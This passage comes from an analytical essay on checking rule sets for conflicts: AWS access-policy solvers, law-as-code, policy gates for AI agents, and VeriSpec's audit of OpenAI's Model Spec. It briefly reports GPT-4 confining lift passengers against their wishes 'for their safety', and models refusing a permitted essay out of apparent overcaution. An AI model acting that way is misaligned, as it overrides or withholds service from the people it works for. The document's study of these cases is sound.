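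The program was tested on 150 pairs of conflicting articles. In 120 of them (80%), neither article cited the other. The pairs come from a hand-labelled collection centred on criminal law, so 80% is not an estimate for the law as a whole. The conflicts are also not necessarily quandaries. Anyone can obey both opium laws by not taking opium, and a judge can stay within both limits by imposing three years in prison. But the articles in each pair cover some of the same facts, which puts them close together in a constraint graph.

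An and colleagues also tested how much the citation network helps to find such pairs. Their basic program placed 57.7% of the conflicting articles among its first 50 results. Adding the citation network raised this share only to 59.3%, although it improved the order of the results more. Adding a list of known conflicts and following these from one article to the next raised the share to 75.0%.

A citation network also treats each section as a single point, so it leaves out the connections within a section. The average section of the US Code has 1,036 words, and some have more than 10,000. A long section can contain dozens of duties and exceptions that share variables. Two provisions that cite the same list of definitions may use entirely different terms from it, but the network still links them through that list as if it were a single variable.

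## What happens when real policies are checked by machine?

Some organisations write their rules in formal languages that a computer can execute. This makes the variables explicit, so a program can identify which rules interact without interpreting prose or following citations. Machines run millions of checks on such rules every day, mostly in a fraction of a second. However, these languages often leave out the features that make consistency hard to check, and many of the checks don't test whether the rules can conflict.

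### Access policies in the cloud

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing provider, write policies about who may use their data. Each statement in a policy allows or denies specific actions by certain users on particular files or services, sometimes only under conditions such as the request coming from a given network address. AWS grants a request only if some statement allows it and no statement denies it.

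This convention rules out quandaries, because a denial always overrides a permission and the system can always refuse. A policy can still allow or refuse the wrong requests. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool for finding such mistakes, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates policies into *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), an extension of SAT that also handles numbers, text and other kinds of data. A solver then searches for a request that one policy allows and another refuses.

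In one example, a course policy lets everyone read everything in a folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. Comparing it with a stricter policy shows that anyone on the internet who isn't listed as a student can read the answers, which is far more access than the course needs.

Comparing policies does not involve the alternation that makes conflict-freeness so hard to check. A policy determines the decision for any given request, so the solver only has to search for a request and does not have to rule out every possible action. The problem is still PSPACE-complete because policies can use wildcards, such as "Exam*" for any name that starts with "Exam". Without wildcards, it would be in NP.

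Most AWS requests involve more than one policy. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why a checker can't analyse each policy separately and combine the verdicts. Suppose Ace, a user in one customer's account, wants a photo from another customer's storage. The storage policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole but doesn't mention Ace. On its own, that policy gives Ace no access, but AWS grants the request if Ace's account passes the permission on. The checker therefore has to test the storage policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account.

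AWS also designed a policy language, Cedar, to make this kind of analysis reliable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that its translation into SMT is decidable and exact, so the solver never raises a false alarm or misses a real difference. Part of the difficulty was describing which situations are possible. For example, team A and team B cannot each be a member of the other, but stating this for all teams requires a "for every" statement, which makes the problem undecidable. The translation instead states it only for the teams and users that the policies under analysis refer to.

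| Tool | Question | Sample | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | Does a policy allow more than another policy or a built-in check does? | 1 million random questions | 99% within 160 ms |
| Multi-policy analyser | What do several policies allow together? | 1 million random requests | median 182 ms, 99% within 349 ms |
| Cedar | Does a rewritten policy set allow the same requests? | three example applications | 75 ms on average |

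There is less information about the defects these tools find. Backes and colleagues give no count of them. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the AWS software and with the official documentation on about 1,500 combinations of policies. The model and the software always agreed, but the documentation was wrong in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected it. Cutler and colleagues give an example from a to-do list application. One rule lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A programmer merges the two rules, and the analyser finds that interns can no longer see their own lists.

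The Cedar analyser can also check a single policy set for defects. AWS lists four kinds: a permission that another already covers, a permission with contradictory conditions, a permission that a prohibition cancels completely, and a set that denies every request of some type.

The clinic's rules would pass this test. Suppose the clinic writes R1 as a permission to share the record in an emergency and R2 as a prohibition on sharing a minor's record without consent. The prohibition overrides the permission only for some patients, so the analyser doesn't report a conflict. To find it, the clinic has to add a requirement that the policy allow sharing in every emergency. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses the fact that many such requirements can be written as Cedar policies, which the solver then compares with the real one. Here the solver would find a counterexample, an emergency involving a minor without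 consent. But the four-rule conflict can't be expressed in Cedar, because R3 and R4 require an action and Cedar rules can only permit or forbid one.

The quick answers seem to come from simple contradictions. Zelkova runs three solvers at once and takes the first answer. One of them, Z3Automata, specialises in complicated text patterns. It was never the fastest in a million cases where no matching request existed, and it was the fastest in 525 of a million cases where one did. Backes and colleagues say that, in their experience, simple text conditions were always enough to rule a request out.

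Some cases are hard for solvers. Both general-purpose solvers fail to determine whether any string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b", even though every string that matches the first pattern also matches the second. Zelkova handles up to tens of millions of questions a day, so even the slowest 1% can amount to more than 100,000 a day.

### Product options and workflows

A *feature model* lists a product's options and the rules for combining them, such as "this driver requires that component". One widely used model of the Linux kernel has nearly 7,000 variables and more than 340,000 clauses. Engineers use SAT solvers to check whether any valid product exists and whether any option can never be selected. Satisfiability is the right test here because whoever configures the product chooses all the values.

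In 2015, Jia Hui Liang and colleagues studied why SAT solvers handle large feature models so easily. At most points in the search, the solver could give a variable either value and still complete a valid product, so it rarely had to undo a choice. Treewidth did not explain how hard the models were to solve. The freedom to choose either value comes from offering customers many options, and a rulebook full of duties might have much less of it.

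Rules about who may perform which task can also be easy to check despite high treewidth. In the *workflow satisfiability problem*, a checker must assign an authorised person to each step of a procedure without breaking rules such as "whoever orders a drug may not also approve it". With ten steps and 1,000 employees, there are 10³⁰ possible assignments.

Most rules of this type depend only on which steps are assigned to the same person, whoever that person is. The checker can therefore go through every way of grouping the steps (115,975 ways for ten steps) and discard those that break a rule. For each remaining grouping, it uses a fast matching algorithm to look for a different authorised person for each group. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of steps.

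Suppose instead that every pair of steps must be assigned to people who have worked together before. Finding ten suitable people is then the Clique problem, which is W[1]-hard. If the easy version requires a different person for every step, both versions have the same primal graph, a clique of ten points, and they differ in difficulty only because their rules take different forms.

A closer analogue of conflict-freeness would be whether the hospital can still complete the procedure whichever two employees are absent. The absences are the situation and the assignment of employees is the action, so finding one valid assignment is not enough to show this.

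### Law as a program

EU Regulation 561 limits how long lorry drivers may drive and work, and sets their rest periods. A device in the lorry records, for each minute, whether the driver is driving, resting or doing other work. Two months of records contain 87,840 entries, far too many to check by hand. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, look for a formal language for writing such laws so that a computer can check the records against them.

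They distinguish three tasks. *Model checking* determines whether a given record is legal. *Consistency checking* determines whether any legal record exists, which corresponds to satisfiability. *Scheduling* is the search for a legal continuation of a driver's record with as much driving as possible. If there is no legal continuation, the driver is in something like a witness situation, although the driver's own earlier violation may be the cause.

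A sequence of minutes is a path, so its treewidth is 1, but the check can still be infeasible. Monadic second-order logic, the language of Courcelle's theorem, can express the regulation naturally, but checking time again grows extremely fast with the length of the formula.

Linear temporal logic, a language widely used for verifying software, avoids this growth but is bad at counting. The regulation caps driving at 56 hours a week. A straightforward formula for this cap lists more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ permitted ways of distributing the driving over the week's 10,080 minutes. A running total needs only 3,361 values, from 0 to 3,360 minutes. Müller and Joosten propose *stopwatch automata*, simple machines that can keep such totals, and construct one for Regulation 561.

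They also mention that the regulation prescribes a universal time standard, UTC, but no recording device uses it. Analysing the rules alone would not reveal this mismatch.

The French tax authority calculates income tax with a program written in a special language that dates from 1990. In 2021 Denis Merigoux and colleagues published a modern compiler for that language, and also Catala, a new language for translating statutes into programs. A Catala rule can have exceptions, and the program reports an error if two exceptions of equal rank apply at once. It detects such a conflict only when someone enters a case in which it arises. While translating the rules for family benefits, the researchers found a bug in the official calculator, but this was a software mistake, not a conflict in the law.

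### Policies for AI agents

AI agents can act on a company's systems by calling tools, for example to change a booking or issue a refund. Companies usually give the agent a written policy and rely on the agent to follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead compiles the policy into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call.

A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules. Each rule blocks certain tools either while a condition holds or until it holds. The conditions come from a fixed list of 34 for three industries. An ordinary program then tests each proposed rule against the list of available tools.

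| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retailer (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Condition needs information the tool call doesn't contain | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 | 7 |

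The retailer's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the customer was identified. The checker repaired the rule by exempting those two.

These figures measure how often the translation went wrong, not how often the companies contradicted themselves. The candidates include many duplicates from the five readings. Removing duplicates and minority versions left ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer.

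The checks take milliseconds because each one only compares lists of names. But they mostly cover one rule at a time, and Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can pass separately and still block each other. For example, one rule may block tool A until the agent has used tool B, while another blocks B until the agent has used A.

Checking the whole set for such deadlocks would also take little computation. The check could start with the tools that nothing blocks, mark the conditions those tools can satisfy, unlock further tools and repeat. Any tool it never reaches is deadlocked. These steps amount to Horn clauses, so the check takes linear time, but it would miss cases where satisfying one condition undoes another.

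A rule can also be consistent but wrong. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, and the rule passed every structural check. The researchers found the error only when they replayed recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

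*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) checks whole rule sets for conflicts. While an agent is in use, the system uses feedback to learn rules for allowing or refusing the agent's actions. Each rule pairs a decision with conditions joined by "and", such as "the data is confidential and the recipient is external". A language model proposes changes to the rules, and a verifier rejects any change that would let two rules with opposite decisions apply to the same action.

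Each condition restricts one field, such as the recipient's affiliation, to values from a fixed list. Two rules therefore overlap exactly when every field has at least one value that satisfies both rules. With 100 rules for allowing and 100 for refusing, the verifier has 10,000 pairs to compare. Comparing pairs finds every inconsistency because each rule requires one of two opposite decisions.

Suppose the system already refuses to send confidential data to external recipients, and the language model proposes allowing whatever a manager has authorised. The two rules overlap when a manager has authorised sending confidential data outside, so the verifier rejects the change and returns the conflicting pair to the language model. This forces a decision about which rule should have the exception. Cedar would accept both rules and, by convention, refuse a request to send the data, without anyone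 noticing the overlap.

In tests on three collections of agent behaviour, the final rules covered about 80% to 89% of actions. The rest can go to a language model, whose decisions aren't guaranteed to be consistent. Removing the verifier lowered the system's accuracy score by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than any other change the researchers tried. But the verifier also rejects malformed rules, so conflicts may account for only part of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule language may not capture requirements that involve timing, relationships or several steps. The clinic's chain from sharing to logging to notifying would be one such requirement.

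*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also applies a solver to much longer documents. It generated 285 test tasks for agents in six domains, some with manuals of more than 50 pages. For each task, language models translate part of a manual twice, once into a list of checks and once into a model of the permitted procedure. An SMT solver then searches for sequences of tool calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two translations give different results. This finds translation errors, but it would miss a contradiction in the manual if both translations reproduced it faithfully. The method also works on one part of the manual at a time, so it doesn't check the whole manual for consistency.

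### Does a fast check mean a sparse rule set?

The speed of these tools shows that the questions they answer are tractable, but not that the rules have low treewidth. Nearly all statements in AWS policies refer to the user, the action and the resource. These three variables are hubs, and together they add at most three to the treewidth. The other variables are conditions such as network addresses, so the treewidth may well be low if each statement has only a few of them.

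Even so, low treewidth would not explain why Zelkova is fast. Its variables are mostly text, with no practical limit on the number of values, so the table method can't list every value. A checker could group all the texts that match the same patterns in the policy, but 30 patterns can produce up to 2³⁰ groups (about a billion) for a single variable. The simple contradictions that Backes and colleagues describe are a more likely explanation.

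The million questions in the Zelkova test probably also include many that are repeated or nearly identical, because some AWS security tools scan the same resources at regular intervals. An easy policy that a tool checks every day therefore counts far more often than a difficult one that someone checks once.

The rules that people formalise are probably easier to check than the rest. Network addresses, minutes of driving and the inputs of a tool are already data, whereas "act in the patient's best interests" would have to be defined first. Designers also restrict their rule languages to keep the analysis fast. This is sensible for building a reliable system, but it makes the results a poor guide to rules written in ordinary prose.

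Narrow rules can still be useful. In simulated airline customer service, the gate built by Yu and colleagues reduced the share of state-changing tool calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. But it used only ten rules, so a solver could test all 1,023 possible groups of them, however densely the rules were connected.

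## How much do the rules in an AI model specification interact?

Model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, are written in ordinary prose and do not come with a list of variables. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Model Spec as consisting of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The Model Spec is therefore easier to split into rules.

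OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. The Model Spec also lists considerations for grey areas and gives short examples of good and bad responses. Each rule has one of five authority levels, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, an arrangement OpenAI calls the chain of command. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks the default against abuse.

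OpenAI wants the rules to be "fully consistent with one another" and tries to note in the text where they might conflict. For instance, the rule against lying refers to the rule about being warm and prohibits white lies told out of politeness.

### How VeriSpec groups the rules

Xie and colleagues built VeriSpec, a system that uses a language model to look for conflicts in a specification, and applied it to the Model Spec of 18 August 2026. OpenAI had already marked 279 passages with short codes, most of which correspond to a principle. Xie and colleagues used an AI coding agent to mark another 126, for a total of 405 rules. For each rule, VeriSpec records when it applies, what it requires, its authority level, and any examples or exceptions that help interpret it. VeriSpec keeps all of this in English because a formal translation might lose distinctions such as the one between "must" and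 "should".

Language models then sorted the rules into 45 topics, such as "output format adherence" and "uncertainty signaling". VeriSpec makes a separate copy of a rule for each of its topics. Since 162 rules have more than one topic, the 405 rules become 625 points in a graph. Two kinds of line join these points, always within one authority level:

- 2,903 *semantic* lines join rules that share a topic;
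- 5,345 *syntactic* lines join rules that are in the same subsection, share a worked example or refer to each other.

VeriSpec grouped the points by topic and level. This produced 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. It then merged the small groups with related ones at the same level, up to a limit of 28 points per group, which left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.

Claude Opus 5 checked each group five times, for a total of 160 requests. To report a conflict, it had to describe a situation in which no response could obey both rules, explain why, and show that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. Two human reviewers then examined each reported conflict.

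### What the audit found

VeriSpec reported thirteen candidates and the reviewers confirmed five, including the one about a program with a syntax error. Another involves the rules that the assistant must comply with local law and must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. If a law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it, the assistant can't follow both rules. Whether this can happen depends on the laws where OpenAI deploys its models.

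In a third case, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", because a program will read the output. One rule requires the assistant to follow such instructions without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August release clarified how assistants should handle false premises, but the conflict remained.

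At least one of the five is not a quandary. A user describes putting their child at risk and then asks the assistant to say they are not a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant may be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. The first rule permits politeness but doesn't require it, so the assistant can obey both by withholding the reassurance.

Xie and colleagues also tried five simpler methods, using the same language model and five attempts each.

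| What the language model received | Reported | Confirmed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, working as a coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Whole document, in a single prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Original text, one section at a time | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules, one section at a time | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, without having to supply the evidence | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
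| VeriSpec's groups, with the evidence required | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Both methods that went section by section found only the legal conflict, whose two rules are in the same section, and missed the one about syntax errors, whose rules are in different sections. The document's layout is therefore a poor guide to which rules interact.

Most of the 221 conflicts reported in the fifth row were false alarms, because an exception, an example or the chain of command resolved the conflict, or because a single response could obey both rules. But a language model usually reports a conflict only when the two rules apply to similar situations, so the number of interacting pairs may be much larger than the five confirmed conflicts suggest.

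The audit probably missed some conflicts. The 160 requests produced only 17 reports, which the researchers reduced to 13 candidates by merging duplicates. The checker therefore reported at least nine of the candidates only once each in five rounds. If it usually finds a candidate only once in five tries, more rounds would probably turn up new ones.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) found similar gaps in rules for AI coding tools. Two language models had to name the existing rules that conflicted with a new one. In one real conflict, between a rule about preserving types and a rule about invalid input that shared no vocabulary, both models missed the conflicting rule in all five attempts. When rules were deliberately written to oppose each other, one model identified nine of eleven conflicts and the other identified five.

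### Does the rule graph show that the rules are sparse?

VeriSpec's graph is less sparse than it first looks, because lines can join only rules at the same level. Semantic lines join about 1.5% of the 195,000 pairs formed by its 625 points. If the copies are spread across levels in roughly the same proportions as the rules, only about 66,000 of those pairs could be joined, and the share rises to 4.4%. Syntactic lines join up to another 5,345 pairs.

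The arrangement of the lines also results from the method. Each point has exactly one topic and one level, so the semantic lines form 113 separate cliques, one for each original group. Twelve groups have at least 12 points, and none has more than 26. The treewidth of the semantic graph is therefore between 11 and 25, and depends only on how finely the researchers divided the topics. When a topic had more than 30 rules, they split it into narrower ones, which made the cliques smaller without changing any rule.

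Copying rules also hides connections. Suppose one rule covers tone and refusals, a second refusals and length, and a third length and tone. With a separate copy of each rule for each topic, the graph is three unconnected lines, one per topic, and its treewidth is 1. With one point per rule, the lines form a triangle, which has treewidth 2. If forty rules overlapped like this, with a different topic for each pair, the treewidth would be 1 with copies and 39 without them. In the Model Spec, the 162 rules with several topics average 2.4 copies each.

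A more basic problem is that sharing a topic isn't the same as sharing a variable. Two rules about response length may apply in different circumstances, and two rules with different topics may constrain the same words. In the syntax-error conflict, VeriSpec filed one rule under "transformation fidelity" and the other under "output format adherence". They ended up in the same group only because VeriSpec merged small groups. No semantic line connects them, so the 1.5% excludes this pair, one of the few known to conflict.

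The graph also understates how many other rules the broadest rules affect. Twenty-one rules fitted no topic clearly, so the researchers assigned each to the closest one. Most of these rules describe how to resolve conflicts between instructions, so they could affect almost any other rule and might be hubs in a constraint graph. The choice to decline a request might also be a hub, since 93 of the 405 rules are about when to decline and how much to help. A single yes-or-no variable for declining would add at most one to the treewidth. How much to help is harder to represent, because a partial answer can leave out many different things.

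### Pairs that the checker never compared

VeriSpec never compares rules at different levels. The last column of this table gives the number of pairs within each level.

| Authority level | Rules | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | 17,955 |
| System | 15 | 105 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 |
| User | 87 | 3,741 |
| Guideline | 108 | 5,778 |
| Total | 405 | 27,589 |

Two thirds of the full set's 81,810 pairs therefore cross levels. Even within a level, the checker could compare two rules only if they were in the same group. Each of the 625 points shared a group with at most 25 other rules, so the checker could compare at most about 7,800 pairs, which is under 10% of all pairs and 28% of those within a level.

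Xie and colleagues justify this by arguing that almost all pairs of rules govern unrelated behaviour, but they did not measure how many do. They found that rules which refer to each other share a topic about seven times as often as random pairs. This is good evidence that the topics reflect which rules the Model Spec's writers saw as related, but weaker evidence about interactions the writers overlooked, which are the most important ones to find in an audit.

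Checking a few hundred random pairs from outside the groups would give a reasonable estimate of how many interact, but it wouldn't rule out conflicts. Roughly 20,000 pairs within levels remain unchecked, and a conflict rate of 0.1% among them would mean twenty more conflicts. VeriSpec's requests cost about 35 cents each, so one request for every pair within a level would cost under $10,000, and probably much less because each request would contain only two rules. Xie and colleagues consider checking every pair prohibitively expensive, but this is not a large sum for a company that trains frontier models.

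Pairs of rules at different levels are left out because the chain of command settles any conflict between them. This works for two rules, but a higher rule can create a conflict between two lower ones. Suppose two user-level rules tell the assistant to explain every refusal and never to give a false reason, while a root rule forbids revealing the true reason. Any two of these rules are compatible, but the assistant can't obey all three when it refuses a request. The root rule takes priority, so the assistant must either give no reason or give a false one, and the chain of command doesn't say which user-level rule should give way. VeriSpec would miss this conflict because it checks only for conflicts between two rules.

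The levels help explain where the confirmed conflicts are. Nearly half the rules are at root level, but the reviewers rejected every candidate conflict at that level. They confirmed one at system level and four at user level. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes root-level instructions as mostly prohibitive and tells the model to default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. A model can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, even if they interact densely. Many user-level rules require the model to act, for example by correcting a false premise or producing code that runs, so doing nothing doesn't always satisfy them.

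### Conflicts found through disagreement between models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in how models behave. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and, for each pair, had language models write a request that forces a choice between the two. They also produced two variants of each request, one slanted towards each value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

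Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divides the models more. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

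Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of the April 2025 Model Spec and had them judge answers from five OpenAI models. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The rate was 0.7% for requests with the lowest disagreement and 9.7% for those with the highest.

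Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the specification may be at fault. They describe requests for risky information that is also useful for legitimate research. Refusing these requests goes against the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering them goes against safety principles.

However, a rule conflict requires that every possible answer fail, and five failures don't establish that. A difficult request might also make models both disagree and fail, even if a careful answer could obey every rule. The judges were also not very reliable. Two judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

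Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and that nobody outside the company knows which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. Conversely, a real conflict causes no disagreement if all the models resolve it the same way. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this violated the principle of presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between that principle and factual accuracy, but the models may just have been too cautious.

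The failure rates also don't tell us how often rules conflict in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to force a trade-off.

Their method still offers some evidence on sparsity. Three versions of 150,000 requests would make 450,000, and over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs. So for most random pairs of values, a language model could write a request that at least appeared to involve both. This makes it harder to assume that most pairs of principles never apply to the same request. But values are broader than rules, and the models that wrote the requests were told to find a trade-off, so the figure can't be applied directly to the 405 rules.

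But people can ask a chatbot for almost anything, and a single message can ask for a translation, legal advice and a joke, so the conditions of most rules can probably hold at the same time. The rules then interact only if they constrain the same part of the response. For example, the assistant can translate literally and still make the joke funny, but it can't add a correction if the answer must contain only the translation.

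### The reorganisation of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). VeriSpec's counts therefore describe an older version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules and kept most of the others as defaults that users and developers can change.

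Removing style rules probably makes the rule set smaller, but it may not make the remaining rules less connected. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict and that the chain of command is essentially unchanged. If each value were a single yes-or-no variable, the five would add at most five to the treewidth. But whether a response minimises harm depends on many facts about the situation, and weighing harm against a user's freedom to choose requires more than two yes-or-no answers.

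OpenAI also moved the section on controlling side effects from root to user level. Under VeriSpec's method, that section's rules would no longer be compared with the remaining root rules, but could be compared with the user-level rules. This would change the graph even if the section's wording had stayed the same.

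## Does the measured structure depend on how the rules are formalised?

A text has a treewidth only once somebody has chosen variables and written clauses. Two people can formalise the same rule and get different graphs without either making a mistake. A measured treewidth therefore describes one encoding, and it is evidence about the rules themselves only if other reasonable encodings would give similar results.

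### One sentence, five graphs

*When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation* (van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging, 2025) discusses a one-sentence offence adapted from the Polish Criminal Code. It punishes anyone who drives under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat. It is unclear whether the threat condition also applies to drunk drivers or only to drivers under the influence of other substances.

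The table treats the sentence as a duty on the court to punish, and gives the primal graph for five ways of encoding it.

| Encoding | Variables | Lines | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable for the whole offence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One variable for alcohol and other substances together | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| All facts separate, threat always required | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| All facts separate, threat required only for other substances | 5 | 8 | 3 |
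| As in the third row, with "intoxicated" and "intoxicated driving" as defined terms | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The first encoding has the lowest treewidth because it represents the whole offence as one variable. That does no harm if no other rule mentions alcohol, but a rule about breath tests would have nothing to connect to. The last encoding means the same as the third and has more variables, but its treewidth is lower because the defined terms let the checker combine the facts a few at a time.

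Van Leeuwen and colleagues call the level of detail an explicit design choice, because a finer model is more accurate but harder to read. They also found that one model can't answer every question about an article. Their model of an article in the Japanese Civil Code could determine whether a loan for use was effective, but not whether the borrower could claim damages, which was the subject of a bar exam question.

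### What re-encoding can and can't change

Defined terms can lower the treewidth much further than this. The safety code with ten chemicals has 45 rules, each forbidding one pair from being stored together, and its treewidth is 9. Together, the rules mean "store at most one of the ten". *Graph Width Measures for CNF-Encodings with Auxiliary Variables* (Mengel and Wallon, 2019) proves that for n items, every list of clauses with this meaning has treewidth n − 1 if it uses only the original variables.

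With helper variables, the treewidth is 2 for any number of chemicals. The encoding numbers the chemicals and gives each one a helper that is true if that chemical or an earlier one is in store. A chemical is allowed only if the previous chemical's helper is false. Each clause then involves one chemical and at most two neighbouring helpers. (In a check over all situations, these helpers again count as actions.) A clumsy encoding can therefore cause a high treewidth.

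But re-encoding can't make every rule set sparse. Mengel and Wallon also prove a lower bound that holds for every encoding. It uses a setup in which two people divide the variables, each taking at least a third. Someone who sees all the values sends both people the same message to convince them that the combination obeys the rules, and each uses it to check their own part. For the division that needs the shortest message, the treewidth is at least a constant times the number of bits in that message. The chemicals need only one bit, which indicates whose part is empty. If even the shortest message is long, the density comes from the rules themselves. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't give a minimum treewidth for a particular rulebook.

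### The argument from broad principles

Conversely, a low treewidth may mostly reflect what the formaliser left out. Many rulebooks contain principles such as "avoid harm", which apply to every action in every situation. Almost any fact can affect whether an action does harm, including a patient's allergies, debts or family. Principles about fairness and privacy depend on many of the same facts, so spelling out all the principles would connect nearly every variable to nearly every other. A sparse graph may therefore mean that the formaliser omitted these principles or reduced each to a single yes-or-no variable whose value someone else must supply.

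The wording of the principles adds to the problem. Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, use "open texture" for vague, ambiguous, underspecified or abstract terms, which they consider an obstacle to processing regulations by computer. Nobody can list in advance every fact that matters to such a term, because new cases keep raising unforeseen ones. Vagueness can also be deliberate. *AGB-DE* (2024), a paper on German consumer contracts, notes that vagueness helps make laws "future proof".

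*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 was told to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids injuring people or letting them come to harm. A previous passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later released them because keeping them there might do more harm. Someone formalising the rules for a lift would be unlikely to include a variable for epidemics.

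He and colleagues also found that language models tend to read principles broadly. When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models they tested sided with the broad reading more often on average. A rule that applies more often has more chances to clash with others, so a formalisation based on narrow readings may miss interactions that occur when a model applies the rules.

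### When a broad principle is harmless

How much a principle adds to the treewidth depends on how the facts determine its verdict. Suppose the clinic adds a sixth rule, "do not harm the patient", and a variable h for harm. It specifies that it is harmful to share a record without consent or to withhold one in an emergency. Each reason becomes a short clause containing h, and the treewidth stays at 2. The new rule creates a sixth witness situation, an emergency involving an adult who has not consented and whose file is not under a legal hold.

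If harm instead depended on all seven of the clinic's variables in a way that didn't break down into separate reasons, a direct encoding would put harm and those seven variables in one bag, and the treewidth would be 7.

So a principle can apply everywhere and still be easy to handle, as long as each reason is enough by itself to make an action harmful. The variable h is then only a hub, which adds at most one to the treewidth, and the checker can remove it and treat each reason as a separate prohibition. The rest of the treewidth comes from the reasons themselves and may be low or high. The sceptic is right that someone has to write the reasons down before anyone can measure their treewidth.

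Balancing is a more serious obstacle. No single reason settles the matter, so the checker has to add up the scores, and this can make the check NP-complete even when the graph is a tree. If the scores are small, helper variables can store the running total. With a cap of 10, four yes-or-no helpers are enough, so each step involves four helpers for the old total, four for the new one and one consideration. On its own, such a rule has an encoding of width at most 8, however many considerations there are. Finely graded scores need more helpers, which increases the width.

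Considerations can also change each other's weight, as when consent matters less in an emergency. If a person could read the facts one by one, keep only a short running note and still reach the right verdict, there is an encoding with low treewidth. If the verdict depends on detailed comparisons between facts from across the rulebook, Mengel and Wallon's lower bound may rule out such an encoding.

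*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a program could check the structure of a balancing argument, for instance whether it discusses every affected right. Such a check is useful for reviewing a decision, but it doesn't determine which action the principle requires, so it can't show that the principle is compatible with the other rules.

Drafters can limit a principle's reach, for example with a scope clause that confines it to one chapter. Exceptions and priorities are less dependable, because exceptions can raise the treewidth and priorities can leave ties. Courts have other ways to deal with conflicts. He et al. mention a rule of interpretation under which neither of two contradictory provisions takes effect if the legislature adopted both at the same time. They point out that AI developers have no comparable institutions. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques each answer using one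 randomly chosen principle, so this step doesn't check for conflicts between principles.

A checker can also avoid defining harm in general by considering only a fixed set of situations. For the clinic, a person could judge all 128 combinations of situation and action and enter the verdicts as data. For a larger rulebook, the person would have to choose a sample. The check would then cover only that sample, which probably wouldn't include the lift and the epidemic.

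### Do people formalise rules the same way?

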